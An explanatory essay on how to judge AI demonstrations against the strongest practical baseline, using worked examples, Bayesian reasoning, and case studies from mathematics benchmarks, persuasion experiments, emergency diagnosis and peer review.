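# Judging AI Demonstrations Against the Strongest Practical Baseline

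## What is the strongest practical baseline?

An AI demonstration is a result that a developer or researcher presents as evidence that an AI system can do something, such as diagnose a disease or write working software. Most demonstrations compare the system, explicitly or implicitly, with something else, such as doctors or last year's model. The performance it is compared with is the baseline. The strongest practical baseline is the best-performing alternative that the user could obtain within the same limits of time, cost and access. The choice of baseline matters because a system can beat a weaker one by a wide margin and still add very little to what people could already do.

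A baseline differs from a control condition, which is the comparison group inside one study, such as participants who have internet search but no AI. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a control condition as a way to isolate the AI's effect within one experiment, and a baseline as a reference point for comparing effects across studies or over time. They interviewed 16 specialists in experiments on uplift, the change in people's performance that access to an AI system causes relative to a stated control condition. Some of these experiments restricted the control group to basic internet search, and others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee said of any such result that "it's always relative to something", and gave the example of studies of the coding assistant Copilot, which arrived when programmers already had autocomplete.

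A system's output also needs to be distinguished from the outcome that matters to the user. If a system lists suspect clauses in a contract, the list is the output and avoiding a dispute is the outcome. Meteorologists make a similar distinction between a forecast's quality and its value. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is an excellent forecast but helps almost nobody make a decision.

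### Four kinds of alternative

Most readers first think of comparing the demonstration with experts working alone. They more easily forget earlier systems and simple methods, such as last year's model, conventional software, a keyword search or a checklist. Another baseline is AI alone, in which an AI system does the whole task without a person, using its harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test). This baseline matters most when the demonstration shows people and AI working together, because the people may be adding nothing or getting in the way. The last kind is an existing human-AI workflow, in which a person and an AI system already do the task together by a stated procedure.

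*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, lets developers use human performance, the scores of earlier models or expert judgement as the reference. Under the standard, developers who use a human reference should report how much time people had, what resources they could use and, if the report calls them experts, their fields of expertise. Whether a comparison is fair depends on these details, which a phrase like "human level" omits.

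Some baselines are meant to compare AI systems with people in general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system. This is sensible for that purpose, but it isn't the strongest practical baseline for a task like checking a company's contracts, because the company would not hire a representative sample of adults to do it.

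### The gain from a new system

The central quantity is the difference between what the new system achieves and what the best available alternative would have achieved:

gain = E[new] − max E[alternative j], over every alternative j in A

E is the expected result, averaged over the tasks the user will actually face. A is the set of alternatives available within the same time, cost and access limits. "New" is the whole way of working that the user would adopt, which may be the system alone or experts using it. The maximum is the highest average that any single alternative achieves when used for all the tasks. Choosing the best alternative separately for each task would give a higher figure, but the user would have to know in advance which one would do best.

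The word "practical" restricts the set A. It excludes the world's leading specialist if she has no free hours, and a method that takes a month when the answer is due on Friday. The same limits apply to the new system and the alternatives, so if the developer gave the new system a hundred attempts at each problem, the alternatives should get as much money and time as those attempts took.

Health agencies have had to write a similar restriction into their rules. The 2026 manual of NICE, which evaluates treatments for the National Health Service in England, requires comparators to be established practice in that service. A drug without regulatory approval for the condition can qualify if doctors already use it routinely, but a drug that NICE has recommended only under managed access, a provisional arrangement while evidence accumulates, cannot. An AI system that its developer has released only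 to a few selected partners is, for everyone else, in a similar position to a managed-access drug.

Established practice is still a narrower idea than the strongest practical baseline. Guidance from iDSI, a network that advises on health spending, describes current best practice as the treatment most likely to be replaced if the new one is adopted. That is roughly what the user does now, which may be well short of the best option within reach. Present practice is the right starting point for a firm's own budget, but judging how much a new system has added to what was possible means also counting alternatives the firm never bought.

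The set A also depends on the date, because the tools on sale change. Evaluators can keep the baseline current or limit it to the tools on sale in a named year, which makes it a fixed-date baseline.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a firm wants to find the faults in its contracts and can afford any of five methods.

| Way of working | Share of faults found |
|---|---|
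| Experts alone | 80% |
| Last year's system alone | 78% |
| Experts with last year's system | 86% |
| New system alone | 84% |
| Experts with the new system | 87% |

The developer could truthfully announce that the new system beats experts by 4 points and its predecessor by 6. But the firm's experts already work with last year's system and find 86% of faults, 2 points more than the new system finds alone. The firm does best by giving the new system to its experts, who then find 87%, so adopting it adds 1 point. In a batch of contracts with 1,000 faults, the firm would find 10 more, while the announcement might lead a reader to expect 40 or 60 more.

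The strongest practical baseline depends on who would use the system. For a shop owner who cannot afford a lawyer, set A contains only last year's system, which scores 78%. That makes it the right baseline for her, and the new system alone improves on it by 6 points. A law firm that has not used AI would go from 80% to 87% with the new system, but it could have gained 6 of those 7 points a year ago with last year's system.

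The example assumes that all five ways of working raise about the same number of false alarms, because otherwise the percentages in the table could not be used to rank them. The share of faults found is a hit rate, and the Joint Working Group points out that a weather forecaster can inflate a hit rate simply by forecasting "yes" more often. Similarly, a reviewer can find every fault by flagging every clause.

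### Augmentation and synergy

A human-AI workflow shows augmentation if it does better than the human alone, and synergy if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Synergy is the stricter test when the AI is better than the human. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems have synergy in mind, since otherwise they would just use the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. They accept augmentation as the useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

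The table below shows the invented contract figures alongside two real results cited from one earlier experiment. That experiment changed the task but kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Margin over human | Margin over better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, last year's system (invented) | 80% | 78% | 86% | +6 | +6 |
| Contracts, new system (invented) | 80% | 84% | 87% | +7 | +3 |
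| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |

The two measures can give very different results. On the hotel reviews, people improved by 14 points with the AI's help, but they would have done better still by accepting its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also worse at judging when to trust it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report in *AutoAnalysis* that published experiments show the same pattern on average, with augmentation but no synergy.

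Neither measure is the same as the gain. In the contract example, the firm finds more faults in the second year, but the margin over the better partner shrinks from 6 points to 3 because the AI is now better on its own. Augmentation with the new system is 7 points, while the gain is 1. Uplift is 7 points if the control group works without AI and 1 point if it has last year's system.

### Precedents in medicine and weather forecasting

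Clinical researchers have long had to choose between comparing a new drug with a placebo and comparing it with the best existing treatment. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an internationally agreed guideline, distinguishes trials meant to show whether a treatment works from trials meant to show how it compares with another treatment. A placebo trial can establish that a treatment works, but the guideline lists "no comparative information" among the disadvantages of such trials. Testing an AI system against untrained volunteers is something like a placebo trial, so outperforming them doesn't show how the system compares with the best existing alternative.

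The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main statement of ethics for medical research, requires researchers to test a new intervention against the best proven ones. It makes exceptions when no proven intervention exists, or when there are compelling methodological reasons for a weaker comparison and participants run no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. The rule exists to protect patients from going without a working treatment for the sake of a trial. A weak comparison in a software benchmark harms no patient, so that reason mostly doesn't apply to AI, but such a comparison still doesn't show whether a new system is better than the best existing alternative.

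The FDA guideline also covers how a comparison with a good treatment can go wrong. Researchers may give the older drug at too low a dose, which is the medical version of a weak baseline (a comparison method that is outdated, badly tuned or short of resources). They may also recruit patients who have already failed to respond to it. A tie can mislead too, because two treatments will look equally good if neither worked in that trial. A less effective treatment can still be worth having if it is safer. Similarly, the contract firm might accept 84% from the new system alone if doing without the experts saved enough money.

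Weather forecasting offers a formula. A skill score compares the error of a forecast with the error of a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the reference)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and a forecast no better than the reference scores 0. The reference is usually either climatology, the long-run average for the place and season, or persistence, the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. According to EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters, the reference normally takes no effort or knowledge to prepare, and both forecasts are scored against the same observations.

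The calculation below shows how much the choice of reference matters. The Joint Working Group publishes a sample of ten daily temperature forecasts with the temperatures that followed. A persistence forecast copies the previous day's temperature, so the comparison covers only the last nine days, over which the mean squared error of the published forecasts is 7.1. The calculation takes the long-run average to be 14 °C, a value the group uses for illustration.

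| Reference forecast | Its mean squared error | Skill of the same nine forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology (always 14 °C) | 31.4 | 0.77 |
| Persistence (yesterday's temperature) | 27.7 | 0.74 |
| Halfway between the two | 18.2 | 0.61 |

The forecasts are identical in all three rows. Averaging two crude methods produces a much better one, so the forecasts' apparent skill drops when they are compared with the average. Even the lowest skill figure is too high by the standard of the gain formula, because a new weather model could beat all three references and still be worse than the model the weather service already runs.

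Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, worked out the general case. He wrote that meteorologists broadly agreed the reference should be the most accurate naive method. An optimal mixture of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone. Researchers had known about the mixture for roughly thirty years by then, but it had made little difference to the references forecasters used.

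## What does a demonstration tell a forecaster?

An impressive result from a new AI system should change a forecaster's estimate of what the system can do very little if experts with existing tools could have produced the same result. She would probably have seen a result like that even if the new system added nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change.

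### Putting the baseline into Bayes' rule

Suppose a developer announces that its system has found a serious security flaw in a popular program. Before the announcement, a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that the system could find flaws that existing scanners and analysts would miss on the same budget. If it can, she thinks there was a 90% chance of an announcement like this one. She still needs q, the chance of seeing the same result if the system adds nothing and existing methods have to produce it. These figures are invented.

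posterior = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × q)

If existing methods would produce the result 60% of the time, the posterior is 0.18 / 0.66, or 27%. If they would produce it only 5% of the time, the posterior is 0.18 / 0.22, or 82%, even though the developer's announcement could be worded identically.

A more polished demonstration hardly helps. With q at 60%, a system that was certain to succeed would raise the posterior only from 27% to 29%. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) make this point about scientific results produced with generative AI in *Phantom Evidence*. They argue that genuine results nearly always look convincing, so a convincing result's value as evidence depends on how often one would appear even without a real effect. They propose measuring that rate by running the whole procedure on a case where the claimed effect is absent. A forecaster could similarly give the same program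 to analysts with last year's tools and see whether they find the flaw.

If nobody has done that check, the uncertainty counts against the new system. A forecaster who thinks q is equally likely to be 60% or 5% should use the average, 32.5%, which gives a posterior of 41%. That is well below the midpoint between 27% and 82%, the posteriors for those two values of q.

Further examples may also add less evidence than they seem to. If the developer announced three flaws, and each was independent evidence with q at 60%, the posterior would rise to 46%. But Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that successes that share a model or a shortcut are correlated, so each additional one adds less evidence. Three flaws of a type that any ordinary scanner catches provide little more evidence than one.

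### Undisclosed attempts and selected examples

The calculation so far assumes that the developer tried one program and would also have announced a failure. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's results in his field as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator".

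Suppose existing methods have a 5% chance of success on each program, and the developer announces only successes. Even if the new system does no better than existing methods, the chance of at least one success to announce after m independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^m.

| Attempts behind the announcement | Chance of at least one success if the system adds nothing | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 82% |
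| 5 | 23% | 52% |
| 20 | 64% | 28% |
| 100 | 99% | 20% |

After 100 attempts, the announcement provides almost no evidence, so the forecaster's estimate stays close to her initial 20%. If she doesn't know how many attempts there were, she has to guess which row of the table applies.

Selection weakens the evidence much less when existing methods have almost no chance of success. If q were one in a million, 100 hidden attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to only about one in 10,000, and the posterior would stay above 99%. So a forecaster needs to know how hard the task was for everyone else as well as how many times the developer tried.

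AI solutions to problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős vary in how informative they are to a forecaster. Many of the solved problems, which come from a website Bloom runs, were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of known techniques. A competent specialist might well have solved them if one had tried. Three others were famous, and mathematicians had published numerous papers and partial results on them, so existing methods had already been tried at length. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current models are good at searching big lists of problems for easy ones. This is useful work, but it makes the average announced success less surprising.

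Developers can avoid the problem by reporting every attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in a public library. The agent resolved nine, a success rate of about 2.5%, which readers couldn't have calculated from nine separate announcements.

### Four claims that one result may seem to support

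People often treat a single demonstration as support for several claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It can be done once | A verified result, and a check that the answer was not already available to the system |
| It can be done reliably | A success rate on tasks chosen in advance, counting every attempt, with repeated runs of the same task |
| It can be done more cheaply | The full cost per success, including failures, checking and staff time, beside the cost of the best alternative at the same quality |
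| It changes what users achieve | Outcomes for users with the system, compared with outcomes for users with the best alternative |

FrontierMath Erdős provides good evidence on some of these. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, often with bigger budgets, Astra brought its total to five.

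The claim that AI can prove a conjecture once is secure for those five, because the checker accepts only a complete proof and there was no known proof for the model to copy. The number of failed attempts doesn't affect this claim.

An average success rate would hide the fact that Astra reliably resolved two conjectures and never resolved most of the others. It resolved 3% of the list under the fixed budget. When the researchers repeated the attempts, it resolved one conjecture six times out of six and another four times out of four. It resolved a third conjecture in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others.

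A headline figure can also depend on the success rate required. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Ord in which raising the required rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon to roughly a quarter.

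Astra's two successes within the budget cost $218 and $247. Including the failures, the run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved conjecture. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five solved conjectures, or at least $44,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be modest for an important open problem. That seems fair, but calling it cheaper would require putting a price on decades of unsuccessful work by mathematicians, which is hard to do. For more ordinary work, Margondai and colleagues note that a popular claim that AI is a hundred times cheaper than professionals leaves out the cost of specifying, checking and integrating its output.

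There is less evidence that AI changes what mathematicians achieve. *AI in math*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures show that mathematicians are using AI, but not how many of the theorems would have appeared without it, perhaps a few months later.

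### Results far below the baseline

A demonstration can inform a forecaster even if it doesn't change outcomes compared with the baseline. A forecaster who required such a change would have ignored the early scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, which turned out to matter a great deal. The requirement does make sense for someone deciding what to buy today, since a system that does worse than the existing alternatives is no use to her.

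FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest are in Tier 4. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Manifold's prediction market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 6.25% (3 of 48 problems) for the day of the announcement. The next two scores below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last two come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

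| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | Original |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

The final score is 97.6% before rounding, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private in the corrected set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 correction changed 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so the first and last rows are not strictly comparable. But most of the rise remains even on the very generous assumption that o4-mini would have solved all 12 changed problems once Epoch had corrected them, and that none of its 3 successes was among the problems removed. Its score would then have been 15 of 41, or 37%.

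Another reason for caution is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on those it had (25%). Astra missed only one problem in the private set, so it must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch withheld from OpenAI. Single runs are also noisy on a test this small. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both.

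In July 2025, anyone who could consult a specialist with a few free days had little reason to use o4-mini on such problems. Fourteen months later, the best system solved nearly all of them. A forecaster could have partly predicted this from the early scores, but how well depended on how they extrapolated. A straight line through the first two scores would have predicted 35% to 40% by September 2026, well under half of what Astra scored.

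### How well forecasters read the trend

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. In one question, it asked how well AI would do on the hard problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark drawn from programming contests, which the institute treats as an indicator of whether AI could speed up AI research. The best model scored 0% on those problems when the benchmark launched. In late 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problem set soon after the survey closed.

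The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader commented under the article that the set contained only 15 problems, which is a reason to be careful about the size of the miss. GPT-5.2 solved five of the problems, while each of the four best earlier models had solved one. The 95% confidence interval around GPT-5.2's score is wide, from about 12% to 62%, and just includes the 14% that the experts forecast.

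In a 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chances of various AI benchmark scores and of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts assigned an average probability of 25% to what actually happened on four such questions, and superforecasters 10%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they didn't underestimate AI progress simply because they were pessimistic about technology.

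Across the 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities, which favour extrapolation.

The pattern continued in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

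Forecasters sometimes predict benchmark scores accurately or even overestimate them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated the score on one software benchmark and greatly underestimated it on a security benchmark.

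The same people predicted the benchmark trend correctly but were less accurate about real-world effects. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern about technology, expecting about three times as much as pollsters found.

### Level and trend

The Tier 4 record refutes the rule as stated, since results far below the baseline helped show how fast AI was improving. But how a system compares with the best alternative now (the level) is a different question from how quickly that comparison is changing (the trend).

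Margondai and colleagues apply this distinction to GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. Graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the experts' on just under half the tasks. Margondai and colleagues regard the legitimate finding as the fact that performance roughly tripled in one model generation, rather than the level it reached.

Progress towards a baseline also may not change outcomes, because it may stall or the test may differ from the work that users care about. Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, where every problem has a known answer, and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, where it had to find and formalise proofs that nobody had found. Both test advanced mathematics, but a forecaster who knew only the first score could easily have been far too optimistic about the second. Success in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to others either. Epoch AI found that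 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

A demonstration supports a claim to the extent that the result would have been unlikely if the claim were false. If the claim is that users can now do something new, the forecaster has to ask how likely the strongest practical baseline was to produce the same result. If the claim is that AI is improving quickly, she should compare the result with those of earlier systems on the same problems and the same budget, with all attempts counted. One score can't establish a rate of improvement, so she needs at least two. To conclude from rapid improvement that what users achieve will change, she also needs reasons to think that the trend will continue past the baseline and that the test resembles the users' work.

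## Which people should an AI system be compared with?

When the best alternative to an AI system is a person, the baseline depends on which people researchers recruit, what task they set and how they score the work. These choices can make the same system look far ahead of people or only slightly ahead.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people on the same task. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

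| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI beat all four groups. If the researchers had tested only crowd workers, they would have measured a lead nearly twice as large as the AI's lead over the debaters. A weaker system that moved opinion by 6 points would have beaten the crowd workers but lost to the other three groups.

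Hackenburg and colleagues made an effort to find strong opponents and help them do well. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote and could earn prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Crowd workers are suitable for testing the claim that AI is more persuasive than an ordinary person, but a charity considering replacing its fundraisers needs a comparison with fundraisers. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.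 These conversations were also in text, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that other groups, such as experienced salespeople or politicians, might do better.

### Specialists in the right field

A professional title doesn't guarantee that someone is a specialist in the task. On 30 April 2026, *Science* published a study of OpenAI's o1 model series by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) is typical of the coverage. The experiment behind the headlines used the records of 76 emergency patients. The o1 model and two physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages, from triage on arrival to hospital admission.

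The two physicians were internists, who mostly treat patients after admission, not the emergency doctors whom headlines said AI had beaten. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objects in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that emergency doctors have far more practice than internists at diagnosing patients from very little information.

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, another critic, allenlimd, gives the share of patients that each diagnosed correctly.

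| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The critics explain the shrinking gap differently. Panthagani points out that the internists caught up at the stage where internists normally work, while allenlimd attributes it to AI having an advantage when information is sparse and losing it as information accumulates. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the information and the physicians' familiarity with the task increased together. Testing emergency doctors on the same triage notes would have helped to separate them.

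The gap between o1 and physician 1 may not have shrunk from triage to admission. At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and physician 1 was right about 42. A rough calculation that treats their answers as independent puts the true difference between 4 percentage points in the physician's favour and 27 in o1's. At admission, o1 was right about 62 patients and physician 1 was right about 60, and the same calculation gives a range from 10 points in the physician's favour to 15 in o1's. Because everyone assessed the same patients, a paired test would be better and would probably give narrower ranges, but it requires the results for each patient.

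The critique is correct that o1's lead over physician 1 at admission is not statistically significant, but it goes too far in calling the two equivalent, since the data are also compatible with a substantial lead for o1. The fall in the lead from 12 points to 3 amounts to seven patients, so it could also be due to chance.

The sample also contains only two physicians, who differed by 5 points at triage and 9 at admission. Even with a thousand patients, the researchers would know very precisely how good these two were but still know little about physicians in general.

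Panthagani also objects to the task. An emergency doctor first tries to rule out conditions that could kill the patient, so a list of diagnoses for chest pain will favour a heart attack over heartburn, even though heartburn is more common. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the scoring penalises the doctor for doing the job properly. Panthagani would rather compare how often AI and doctors miss deadly conditions. A separate experiment in the *Science* study measured something similar, and found that a model from the o1 series was not significantly better than physicians.

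### Average, best and pooled scores

Once researchers have found the right specialists, they still have to choose which score to use. They can take the average, the best individual score, or a pooled score that counts a problem as solved if anyone solved it.

The best score depends heavily on how many people took part. Suppose experts' scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With two experts, the higher score is their average plus half the gap between them. The expected gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations, so the higher score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. For n experts the formula is:

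E[best of n] = μ + σ ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ(x) is the chance that a given person scores below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. The factor n appears because any of the n people could be the one who scores x, and the factor Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the others all score lower.

The table applies this to an invented test on which experts average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and an AI system scores 70.

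| Experts tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score | Chance that the AI beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 65.6 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71.6 | 42% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.4 | 18% |

Suppose an AI does better than about 84% of experts. A developer who recruits two experts will probably be able to announce that the AI beat the best human, but one who recruits ten probably won't. Reporting the percentage is more informative because it doesn't systematically rise or fall with the number of people tested.

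The best score is also partly luck. If half the variance in scores comes from luck on the day, the top scorer out of ten will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in the first test but only 0.77 in a second. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the best people in one round and scoring them in another. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues held a persuasion tournament that 1,154 crowd workers entered, invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and counted only the new conversations.

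They also checked whether any individual could match the AI, using a method that pulls each person's result towards the group average to allow for luck. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received extra coaching, against 13.9 for the AI. This is much stronger evidence against any individual matching the AI than a comparison of averages, because it covers 275 people.

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems. If a system's scores vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 5 points, its best of ten attempts will be nearly 8 points above its average. Comparing that best score with the average expert's score gives the AI an advantage that the experts don't get. A user would see the benefit only if she could tell which attempt was best.

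In a 2025 contest that Epoch AI held at MIT, whether OpenAI's o4-mini beat the humans depended on which human score it was compared with. About forty subject experts and exceptional undergraduates worked in eight teams on 23 FrontierMath questions for 4.5 hours, with internet access but no generative AI. On its medium reasoning setting, o4-mini solved 22% of the questions. The average team solved 19%, and the eight teams together solved 35%.

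The model beat the average team by less than one question. Epoch AI says that teams generally solved between 13% and 26% of the questions, and 26% is six questions, one more than the model solved. So the model was roughly level with a typical team and probably behind the best one.

Epoch AI thought neither the average nor the combined score was quite fair. The average was probably too low, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. The combined score gave people eight chances at each question and the model only one. As a compromise, Epoch AI chose a human score of 20% to 30% on these questions.

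The combined score is also a poor guide to what a client could obtain, because someone who hired all eight teams could receive up to eight different answers to a question and would have to work out which was right. The teams must also have largely solved the same questions, which limits the benefit of hiring all eight. Together they solved 35%, whereas they would have solved about 81% if each team had an independent 19% chance on every question.

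Epoch AI also estimated how people would do on the whole of FrontierMath, which has a smaller share of the hardest questions. Reweighting the results by difficulty raised the average team's score to 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same method predicted a score of 37% for o4-mini, which had actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. Giving people and the AI the same questions is safer than adjusting the scores afterwards.

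### Tools and time

Researchers sometimes restrict people's tools to find out what they can do unaided. In Microsoft's 2025 study of MAI-DxO, its system for diagnosing difficult cases, physicians could not use their usual resources. This restriction makes sense for testing what doctors know. But a doctor with a puzzling patient would look things up or ask a colleague, so the physicians' score in such a study is likely to be below the strongest practical baseline. The FrontierMath contest was more realistic because participants could search the internet and use code, although many mathematicians now use AI too.

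Time limits can also lower the human score. If four or five people share 23 questions for 4.5 hours, they have 47 to 59 person-minutes per question, while a specialist typically needs several hours. The model needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem, but Epoch AI thought it very possible that people would improve substantially with more time. The contest score is a reasonable baseline for a client who needs an answer this afternoon, but it is too low for one who can wait a week.

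People and AI systems given equal time may not produce equal amounts of work. In the persuasion experiments, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In a follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI limited to roughly human speed and length. They also gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The restricted AI tied with them (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead).

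Whether the restriction is fair depends on what the comparison is for. The tie suggests that the AI is no more persuasive per message than a very good debater. Without the restriction, it wins by fitting in more material, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. But a campaign choosing who should answer its messages has no reason to slow the AI down, so the unrestricted result is the relevant one. The advantage may not last, though. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's lead over human persuaders had fallen to 1.5 points.

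In METR's time horizons, the human baseline is the time people take to complete a task, which is expensive to measure for long tasks. In the January 2026 version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. If the estimates are too long, models will appear to complete longer tasks than they can. This matters more as models improve, because their scores increasingly depend on the long tasks.

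### Instructions, incentives and dates

People may do badly on a test because nobody asked them to do what it measures. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint on medRxiv called *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The team gave 15 AI models three papers containing errors that researchers had inserted for a 2008 study. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, while the 607 human reviewers in the 2008 study had found an average of 27%.

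According to the Polish technology site GeekWeek, the reviewers did not know that the papers contained deliberate errors, and nobody had told them to list every mistake. Some may have stopped once they found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper. That is sensible when reviewing for a journal, but it produces a low score on this test. The computer scientist Nihar Shah called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking.

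Another problem is that the human baseline dates from 2008, when some of the reporting standards that today's models have learned were not yet in general use. Rust's team also tested the models on 58 trials published in 2026, partly to check that they had not memorised the old papers, and the best result was 99%. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation, but the human figure is still from 2008.

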